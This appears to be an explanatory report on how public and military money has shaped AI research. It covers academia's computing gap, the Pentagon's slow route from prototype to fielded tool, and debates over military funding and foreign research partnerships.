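Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced this form of attention for machine translation in 2014, and they thanked several Canadian public funders in their paper. Three years later, a team at Google built a network that relied on attention and dropped the step-by-step processing of earlier designs, which made training much faster on graphics chips. The Google paper lists no government funding.

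Training from human feedback turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. University researchers in Texas had trained programs from human feedback in the late 2000s.

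The private sector developed the technique from reinforcement learning, which public money had supported for decades. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* makes this connection by listing chatbots among its uses.

The table cannot give a federal percentage because the result depends on which ingredients are counted. The federal role would look larger if the table included the internet, which began as a Department of Defense network, and much smaller if it included the cost of building and running the huge computers that train today's models.

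### Who builds AI models now?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced 5, universities alone produced 1, and other organisations produced the remaining 2. Between 2014 and 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the universities with the most, produced 26 each.

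These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose definition of "notable" partly explains the gap. According to Our World in Data, a model can qualify if it improves on the best earlier results, is widely cited or is historically significant. It can also qualify if it has more than a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train, which is true of few university models.

The count also measures only finished models, so a model that a company trains with a university's method counts as the company's. The figures are good evidence that companies now build the leading models, but they are of little use for tracing where the methods come from.

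#### The computing divide

Universities build few leading models mainly because they lack computing power. Suppose a university laboratory has eight H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training a model that needs 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models in 2023, would take the laboratory about 99 years. A company with 20,000 of the same chips could do it in about two weeks.

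In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals 17.1 million H100 chips. That capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a university that bought a few hundred chips every year would fall further behind.

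Researchers can still do useful experiments on a smaller scale. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) estimated that academics could reproduce a language model with a billion weights in 18 days on four chips, where its original developers had used 64 chips for three days. But some behaviour appears only in much larger models, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

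The National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in 2024 to give researchers access to computers, data and AI models, with companies donating some of the resources. Shared computers help with moderate-sized experiments, but a programme that divides computing time among hundreds of projects can hardly support training frontier models.

Even a university with enough chips would have to work out much of the method for itself, because developers keep the training code for most notable models secret. Stanford HAI reports that they did not release it for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and made it fully open source for only 4.

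### Does public money still start what companies finish?

Many academic computer scientists describe a cycle in which public money pays for new ideas and trains researchers, and companies then hire those researchers and turn the ideas into products. *Federal Funding of Academic Research* (2025), a special issue of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes this cycle. The University of Chicago's *Federal Budget Cuts Threaten to Decimate America's AI Superiority* makes the stronger claim that generative AI "sprouted from NSF-funded fundamental university research".

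Reinforcement learning fits this description well, but the stronger claim leaves out too much, including the Air Force and Navy, the Canadian agencies, and Google's own research on the transformer. The sources for these claims also have an interest in the outcome, since universities depend on federal grants and were defending them against proposed cuts.

Others could reasonably conclude from the same history that AI no longer needs public research. The clearest federal contributions in the table date from the 1970s to the 2000s. Since then, companies have made the transformer practical, trained the largest models and hired many of the leading academics. They can also test ideas at full scale, which is often the only way to learn whether they work.

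This may be true of building frontier models, but recent products are a poor test of recent public research. Reinforcement learning took about 45 years to get from the first Air Force project to ChatGPT. Somebody who judged the project by the commercial AI of 1990 would have called it a failure. Research that agencies fund today may take just as long, or may never lead to anything.

Some public research still reaches companies quickly. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published *FlashAttention*, a faster way to calculate attention on graphics chips. The usual method writes large tables of intermediate results to the chip's main memory, which is slow. FlashAttention works through the text in small blocks that fit in a much faster memory and gets the same answer. Developers of language models soon adopted it. The paper acknowledges support from the National Institutes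 of Health, the National Science Foundation, and Army and Navy research offices, along with many companies.

FlashAttention suggests that universities can still improve the largest models without training one themselves. Developing it required knowledge of algorithms and chips, and the researchers could demonstrate the speedup on a few machines. One example cannot establish how common such contributions are, but it shows that some important new methods still come from outside companies.

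Public money therefore seems most useful for ideas that researchers can test cheaply and for training the people whom companies later hire. Fieldhouse and Mertens provide some evidence for the training benefit. They found that about ten years after an increase in non-defence research funding, the number of new science and engineering doctorates was more than 1 percent higher.

The Air Force can also learn from the history of reinforcement learning that a grant does not need a practical target. The 1977 project had no dataset, scoring rule or product in view, so it would have been hard to judge in a contest.

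## Why does research that works still fail to enter military service?

A working prototype still needs a sponsor, permission to run on a military network, and money for years of upkeep. Different people control these, and most of them can stop a project without being held responsible for the loss.

Suppose a university team enters the Accelerator's pilot-training challenge and builds a program that identifies each manoeuvre in a simulator flight and grades it as an instructor would. The program does well on the published recordings, and the team wants a training squadron to use it every day.

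| Step | Who decides | Who usually pays | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A commander or an innovation office | The innovation office, from research money | The officer who wanted the tool changes posts |
| Real data | The unit that holds the recordings, with its lawyers | The unit, in staff time | Privacy rules, or a simulator maker that controls the data format |
| Security approval | The official responsible for the network | The sponsor or the developer | A long review, which may start again on another network |
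| Testing | The training command and Air Force testers | The sponsor | Too few instructors, or too few examples of rare mistakes |
| Budget line | Air Force headquarters, the Defense Secretary's office and Congress | The Air Force's purchasing and operating budgets | A missed planning deadline, or more urgent needs |
| Upkeep and retraining | The office that manages the training system | The operating budget, every year | No company to support the tool |

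The challenge recordings are enough for laboratory work, but the squadron may use a different simulator. Its records also identify real students, so the team needs a new agreement to see them.

Before the program can run on a military network, a senior official has to sign an "authority to operate", which accepts the remaining security risk. That official will get the blame for a breach but little credit for better pilots, so asking for another review is the safe choice. AI makes this harder because retraining changes the program the official approved. Unless the approval covers updates in advance, the team may need a new approval each time it retrains the program.

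Testing can require more data than a squadron has. Suppose the commander wants to be 95 percent sure that the program misses fewer than 1 in 100 unsafe landings. The testers then need about 300 unsafe landings on which it makes no mistakes, because a program that misses exactly 1 in 100 would still have a 5 percent chance of getting them all right:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Getting a budget line may be the slowest step. The Air Force proposes its spending in a five-year plan, the program objective memorandum, which it normally finishes more than a year before the first of those years begins. A tool that passes its trials in December 2026 is too late for the fiscal year 2028 plan. Its first regular chance for funding is fiscal year 2029, which begins 22 months after the trials, in October 2028. If Congress starts that year with a stopgap law, new programmes usually have to wait for the full budget.

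Someone has to fund a working tool after its research grant ends and before the purchasing money arrives, a period known as the valley of death. If the engineers and computing cost $600,000 a year, a 22-month gap costs $1.1 million.

A tool can also get worse after it enters service. If the Air Force changes its syllabus or buys new simulators, flights will look less like the ones the program learned from, and its grades will become less reliable. Someone has to notice, collect new examples and retrain the program. Few university groups could promise to do that for ten years, so the researchers would probably have to start a company or license the program to one.

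### Why the office that likes a prototype cannot buy it

Congress provides separate money for research, for buying equipment and for operating it, and officials can move only limited sums between these accounts without permission. An innovation office usually has research money, which can pay for a prototype, but managers of established programmes control the purchasing money. To adopt a new grading tool, those managers would have to spend less on something they had already planned, such as simulator repairs.

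Large purchases also normally start from a requirement, a formal statement of what a service needs. Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2024 that "all material funding of any scale is derived via the requirements process". *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) quotes his complaint that this process tends to produce requests for better versions of what people already have. A tool that nobody in the training command had imagined is therefore unlikely to appear in a requirement.

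The Defense Innovation Unit tries to solve this by finding a military partner first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) that partners paid more than 90 percent of the cost of the unit's prototypes. The unit made 450 prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, and 62 of them led to production awards.

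The unit reports a success rate of 51 percent, counting only projects with at least one finished prototype. The 62 awards are about 14 percent of the 450, but that percentage understates the unit's success because many prototypes were unfinished and some projects paid several companies to try different approaches. Officials told GAO that even when a prototype works, the programme office may struggle to find long-term funding.

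Two of the unit's projects show how much the timing of funding can matter. Companies finished two prototypes of a small undersea vehicle in 2019, but the Navy did not give one of the companies a production contract until 2023. The other project developed software that analyses open-source data, partly to help soldiers find targets. The unit took on this project because its partner had already planned funding for a later purchase. A company finished the prototype in 2023, and the unit reported a production award in November 2024.

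Congress has since given the unit its own money to get equipment into service. The unit had about $983 million for fiscal year 2024, more than five times what it had the year before, and $589 million of the 2024 money was for fielding. But in September 2024 it still had no measurable goals for its new strategy, so GAO concluded that the unit could not tell whether it was making progress.

### What happens to companies that narrowly win an award

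Companies that win research awards may simply be better than those that lose, so Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won Air Force small-business research awards with companies that narrowly lost.

Three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. If there was money for 30 awards, the companies in 30th and 31st place were probably much alike, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the award. The main estimates use all applicants, with more weight on those near the cutoff. Using only the two companies on either side of it gave similar results.

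The Air Force ran two kinds of competition in the same period. In conventional ones, it asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, it also ran open ones, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Howell and colleagues followed them until early 2023.

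| | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Size of first award | About $50,000 for 3 months | About $150,000 for 9 months |
| Chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Chance of later venture capital | Up 12 points | No gain |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain |
| Chance of more small-business awards | No change | Higher, though the evidence is weak |

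By these estimates, 100 open awards would cost about $5 million and lead to 11 more companies winning a later military contract, or roughly $440,000 per additional company. That excludes the cost of running the competition and of any later awards.

The freedom to propose an idea seems to matter in itself, probably because companies know of uses for their technology that the Air Force has not considered. Open calls attracted younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley, which could explain the difference. But among 507 companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Conventional competitions with broader topics also produced more patents than those with narrow ones.

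Winners of a first award can apply for a second, worth $300,000 to $2 million, to build a prototype, but Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning the second award. The chance of getting one may still help make the first award valuable to investors. The lack of a measured effect fits the view that money for prototypes is not the main thing missing, although it can't show what is.

The study's main weakness is that Howell and colleagues count any later military contract outside the programme as adoption of the technology. They could link contracts only to companies, not to particular inventions, so a company that won an award for one product and a contract for another would count as a success. The contract might also pay for more research, and it need not lead to a program of record. The estimate for contracts is also imprecise, and one of the four researchers worked for the Air Force.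 Even so, the study is much better evidence than a list of successful companies.

Anduril is on many lists of companies that succeeded after winning government awards. Its first US government contract was an open award in 2019, and by 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. It already had venture capital backing when it applied and might have succeeded without the award.

### Other ways to bridge the gap

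The small-business award programmes that Howell and colleagues studied lost their legal authority on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026 that runs to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A six-month gap is hard on a start-up whose first award lasts only three months. *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory has since gone back to awarding research contracts to industry.

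The new law addresses the missing budget line. Agencies can give up to $30 million to a company that has won a second-stage award, if the company raises an equal sum from new private investors or other government sources. At the Department of Defense, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the five-year plan. Congress could still refuse to fund the technology, but someone with influence over a purchasing budget has to support the project before it gets the award.

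**Other transactions** are agreements outside the normal procurement rules that let officials and companies negotiate terms from scratch. Congress first allowed DARPA to use them in 1989. The first went to a start-up that made fast gallium arsenide microchips, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). If the department held a competition for the prototype, it can buy the finished product from the same company without holding another. This saves time, but the buyer must still secure funding for the purchase first.

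GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the department committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through these agreements in fiscal year 2024 and $2 billion to production. These sums don't show how much of the work succeeds, because production can move to a standard contract. Of 18 weapon projects that GAO examined, 10 planned to make that switch. The department does not track which standard contracts grew out of these prototypes, so it doesn't know how often its most flexible contracts lead to equipment in use. In September 2025 its inspector general announced an *Audit of Prototype Other Transactions and the Use of Follow-On Production* to examine how well the department manages the move from prototype to production.

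The AI Accelerator works under a cooperative agreement, which supports research in which government staff take a substantial part. This suits the early steps, since researchers work with officers who know the problem and can help them get data. But because the agreement is meant to support research, the Air Force would need a separate contract to buy the finished grading tool.

DARPA's Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative pays for research teams to hire an experienced executive, who looks for investors and customers. This could help the university team start a company, but even with investors, the company would still need the Air Force to plan a purchase. DARPA also makes agreements with the military services about taking over its projects, though these cannot guarantee money in a later budget.

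### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Hegseth told the department to use other transactions by default for purchases made through its faster process for buying software. That December GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), a market analysis, found "no real increase" in the use of such methods, though nine months is a short time for a change in contracting to show up in spending data.

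In November 2025, Hegseth announced a larger change that would make speed the organising principle. "Portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials in charge of separate groups of programmes, and are supposed to have more freedom to move money and effort between related projects. This could help the grading tool, because one person could weigh it against other ways to improve training. But Congress still controls the accounts, and an executive with a fixed budget has to cut something else to pay for the tool.

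According to ExecutiveGov, GAO found in its 2026 annual assessment that expensive programmes had again delayed important milestones, casting doubt on the department's 12-year average for delivering a new capability. In the subtitle of *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, GAO warned that the services' reforms of requirements and portfolio management "risk missing goals". It is too early to judge the reforms by delivery times because most large programmes began under the old rules.

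GAO has also criticised adding special offices and contracts to an unchanged system. OrangeSlices AI's *GAO Defense Acquisition Reform* reports GAO's view that the Defense Innovation Unit and various financial flexibilities "remain largely workarounds". The undersea vehicle is an example, because a faster route to a prototype was still followed by a wait of several years for production.

### Does a public challenge help after the prototype?

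A challenge mainly helps with the first two steps in the table. It gives the team data to start with, and a good score may persuade a commander to become a sponsor. It can also provide a first test. But the team still needs security approval, a trial with the squadron's own students, a budget line and a support contract.

Organisers can arrange a trial on a cyber training range, where military users can try software in conditions closer to real operations and report problems while the developers can still fix them cheaply. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) describes an exercise on a Department of Defense range that included a prototype sensor from the Accelerator's network traffic challenge. But an exercise only tests the sensor, and someone other than the organisers still has to buy it before it can enter service.

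The Air Force awards suggest another limit of challenges. A challenge leaves the method open but fixes the problem in advance, somewhat like a conventional competition. Howell and colleagues found their gains where companies could also choose the problem. The comparison is loose, because conventional topics were often much narrower than "grade this manoeuvre" and a challenge is open to people who would never apply for a military contract. Still, it suggests that the Air Force should also let entrants propose uses that the organisers had not considered.

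To help with the later steps, an organiser could borrow the condition in the new small-business law. Before releasing the pilot data, the Accelerator could ask the training command to name an official who would plan funding for a tool that met an agreed standard. If no official agreed, the challenge might still be worth running for its research value, but entrants would know not to expect a purchase.

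### Does slow adoption protect people?

Some delay is justified, because a flawed tool for grading student pilots might pass one who is not ready to fly, and a flawed targeting tool could get civilians killed. Stopping a weak project is also a kind of success. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which wants faster adoption, advises programme managers to "kill underperforming projects early".

A prototype can have a sponsor and a production agreement, which most never get, and still not be ready for soldiers. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for a modified commercial augmented-reality headset. Hardware and software problems then caused delays, and the Army cut the programme back and planned a competition for a new version.

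Yet a slow process is not necessarily careful. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that the department's most expensive weapon programmes had wasted billions since 1990 while often failing to deliver anything usable. The squadron would learn from 300 test landings, but not from waiting 22 months for a budget line. During that wait, instructors would keep using the old methods and the program's training data would become outdated.

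The recent reforms have cut into testing, which is a useful source of delay. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered job cuts at the department's independent testing office. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them.

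The Pentagon's testing office now oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops because of cuts to the office.

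Hegseth defended the wider overhaul by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is strong when soldiers rely on outdated equipment and can easily stop using a new tool that works poorly. It is much weaker for an AI system that selects targets, because people may die before anyone discovers a fault.

Earlier testing could save time without this trade-off. In an audit, GAO recommended that the department involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The department fully accepted 7 of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly accepted 5. For the grading tool, this would mean asking testers at the start which unsafe landings to record, so that the squadron could record them while the team was building the program.

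## What are the objections to military funding of open academic AI research?

Some critics oppose any military funding of university AI research, even when the research succeeds and the results are public. They argue that the money steers what academics study, that open results help rival states, and that the public ends up subsidising companies.

### Does military money steer academic work?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that the label "basic research" lets academics avoid moral questions about weapons while the military shapes their agenda. They drew on 7,187 PDF documents, dated late 2007 to late 2023, from 9,292 Department of Defense calls for research proposals on the US government's grants website.

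To help them choose what to read closely, the researchers made the documents searchable, grouped programmes that recur each year, and used a topic model, a program that sorts text by which words tend to occur together. They did not count how many calls mention the battlefield, and they describe their analysis as "indicative".

One of their examples is the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds individual professors. The call advertises "ambitious 'blue sky' research" with no product in mind, but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". In another call, for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army asked for research on lidar that could survey a battlefield "in support of field artillery targeting".

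The fellowship's topics also changed. In 2016 its neuroscience section included devices that connect the brain to a machine and help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the section treated the brain mainly as a source of ideas for AI, and the devices as a way to link soldiers with AI systems. A professor who wanted to study recovery from injury would have had less reason to apply.

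A call for proposals is weak evidence of what researchers go on to do, though it is good evidence of what an agency hopes to get. An applicant may add a paragraph about artillery to her proposal and then carry out the study she had already planned. Widder and colleagues did not examine the awards, and they acknowledge that doing so would deepen their research. A stronger test would compare the later papers of professors who narrowly won a military grant with those of professors who narrowly missed one, much as Howell and colleagues compared companies.

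Academics also influence what the military funds. According to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, new techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became popular among academics. Until about 2020 the department distrusted deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. It criticized the method's "crippling fragility" in calls from 2017 and 2018, and excluded it altogether from several calls. Academics took it up anyway, so the department's power to steer the whole field was limited. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment", which is a more modest claim than military control and fits their evidence better.

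### How benchmarks changed language research

Interviews with researchers provide more direct testimony that a funder's rules can change a field. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA that came with no required results. They would build a small demonstration, and colleagues who mostly knew one another would judge whether it was impressive.

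Benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a numerical score, became prominent in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One interviewee credited this change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up the new attitude as "show me the metrics". Researchers now had to report scores every year.

The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this helped. Some regretted that ideas that did not score well immediately lost funding, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others said that comparing scores brought people together and got rid of elegant methods that worked badly.

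The interviews record the memories of a small and mostly North American group, all of whom had succeeded in the field. They also can't separate DARPA's influence from other causes, since the field was also becoming too large to rely on personal reputation and was adopting statistical methods from machine learning. DARPA had also been organising shared tests since the 1980s, well before Tether. Still, it is plausible that researchers who need a higher score each year will avoid ideas that may take ten years to work.

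This pressure matters for the AI Accelerator because its challenges also reward high scores. But the pressure comes from how the funder measures success, and a civilian agency with the same rules could have the same effect. The Air Force's first reinforcement learning project required only reports, which shows that the military can also fund research without demanding quick results.

### Who would pay instead?

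Supporters of military funding reply that it has produced real civilian results, as reinforcement learning shows, and that academics remain free to publish. The department's definition of "fundamental research", which dates from 1985, covers basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. Free publication lets outsiders check the work, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a professor can publish everything and still have chosen the topic because funding was available for it.

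They also reply that companies would steer academics instead. In 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a language model from Google. A paper can cite BERT without using it, but Gururaja and colleagues report that researchers regarded popular software tools as "implicit funding". The tools make some projects easier and leave others relatively hard, so a company can influence a laboratory without giving it a grant.

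Civilian agencies could fund academic AI research instead, but replacing the military's money would be expensive. By NITRD's count, they would have had to increase their core AI spending by nearly half in fiscal year 2025 to cover what defence spent, although not all of the defence money went to universities.

### Does openness help rival states?

Open research helps rivals because foreign military laboratories can read the published papers. Research partnerships can help them more than papers do, because partners also learn which approaches failed and may get to use each other's equipment. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objects mainly to these partnerships. AIP, an American federation of physics societies, quotes him as saying they "empower China's military".

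Defenders of openness reply that it attracts talent and exposes errors. The Accelerator's challenges offer some evidence for both. The winner of the satellite contest came from a German university, and early entrants found faults in the pilot-training data.

How much a rival gains from open research depends partly on what it could have produced itself. Another country could repeat the Ottawa survey flights, but the accuracy of a navigation system on a particular military aircraft is more sensitive, and the Accelerator left it out of its public account of the C-17 trial. A project can therefore publish its methods and keep some results secret.

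#### The current American rules

The defence law for fiscal year 2026 bars the Department of War from funding fundamental research that a university carries out with any institution on the "1286 list", named after a section of an earlier law. The department can grant exceptions case by case. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names many military academies, but also large civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Tsinghua has produced as many notable AI models as Stanford, but only its centre for security studies is on the list.

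The Department of War's current policy (2026) goes further than the law. It covers 13 government lists and forbids using a listed organisation's equipment. If a researcher has co-written a paper in the past five years with someone at a listed institution, the department requires steps to reduce the risk, but it should not reject a proposal for that reason alone.

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships within two weeks or risk losing funding. MIT was among them, according to an unnamed official cited in *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped create the original list of foreign institutions, and she said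 most of the council's members had since moved away from partnerships with them.

The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list. The number shows that universities still had ties the department wanted to end, but it is not evidence that sensitive research had leaked through them.

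Congress has considered stricter rules in the SAFE Research Act, which would have made grant applicants disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. AAU, an association of leading research universities, argued that existing safeguards were working and that the bill would duplicate or contradict them.

The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) welcomed the bill's removal from that year's defence legislation. The group had warned that a vague definition of "affiliation" could lead to biased enforcement, and pointed to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that led to the targeting of hundreds of American scientists of Chinese descent. If new rules drive such researchers away, the United States loses some of the talent that openness is supposed to attract.

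Moolenaar is now promoting another bill, the SIRA Act, which would stop every federal agency from funding research with restricted organisations. The Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) defends the bill with material from committee investigations, enforcement cases and inspectors general. This material can show that abuses happened, but deciding whether a wide ban is worthwhile also requires estimating what the lost collaborations would have produced.

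These rules restrict partners, money and equipment, but not publication. A listed university needs a waiver to join a department-funded project, but it can still download the resulting paper. Anyone who thinks the papers themselves are too dangerous would have to argue for secrecy, which would end open research on the subject.

### Does the public pay twice?

One objection is that public money may pay for work that companies would have done anyway. This objection applies much more to weather forecasting than to the grading of student pilots. For defence research as a whole, economic studies suggest that public money does not simply replace companies' own spending, at least at first.

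The other complaint is that the government pays to develop an idea and then has to pay again for a product based on it. Magnetic navigation looks like an example, since Air Force researchers did much of the early work and SandboxAQ now sells a system. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small companies can own inventions they make with federal money, while the government keeps a free licence to use them. But that licence covers only the invention, and an air force also needs a tested product that somebody will maintain.

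One objection is that the public pays twice, first for the research and then for the product built on it. Suppose the public spends $5 million on research, a company spends $45 million turning it into a product, and the Air Force buys the product for $60 million. The public has paid $65 million, and if the company repaid the full cost of the research, that total would fall by less than 8 percent. The objection is stronger for software when the published code makes up most of the product. Releasing the code freely, as finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge did, helps because other companies can then compete to support it.

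Even if the Air Force got good value, some people will think it unfair for the company to keep all of its $15 million profit, because taxpayers took the early risk.

### What universities allow, and what their members dispute

Carnegie Mellon University got 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense, according to a 2023 university presentation that Widder and colleagues cite. The university normally requires that researchers be free to publish. It allows restricted work in "semi-autonomous units" outside the academic departments, and inside the departments by exception. MIT similarly does most of its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus.

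These rules protect publication but do not settle which military projects are acceptable. In a debate at Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, people distinguished weapons research from other military research. They did not count Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as weapons research because the university had not mounted a weapon on it. That distinction may satisfy someone who objects only to building weapons, but not someone who objects to helping an army fight.

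The Pittsburgh news site PublicSource reported in 2024 that Carnegie Mellon students had protested against the university's military work. Staff are also divided. Widder and colleagues write that the university's "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" largely inspired their paper. One of them, Sireesh Gururaja, was a researcher there and acknowledges that military funding partly supported his work, though not this project.

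Protests have sometimes changed a university's role in military research. During the Vietnam War, students and staff at MIT campaigned against its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, and in 1973 the university made the laboratory independent. The laboratory continued its missile work, so the separation changed MIT's role more than the work itself.

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, pledged in 1950 and again in 1967 not to do research for military purposes. In 2015 the defence ministry began funding university research directly for the first time, which set off a national debate. According to Tatsujiro Suzuki's *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the council responded in 2017 by calling for more money for civilian research, in which scientists choose their own direction and publish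 without restriction.

A commitment of this kind rests mainly on values. Evidence that military research improves weather forecasts may persuade someone who doubts its usefulness, but a pacifist can accept that evidence and still refuse the money. Someone who thinks universities have a duty to help defend their country can likewise keep that view after learning that the grants influence research topics.

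People who disagree about military funding could still agree on disclosure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes that institutions declare their military funding and affiliations, which would let students and staff decide what to join. It also proposes separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding. This separation would be much harder to reconcile with dual-use research. The magnetic navigation project, for instance, depended on Air Force officers and university researchers working together on data that airlines can also use.
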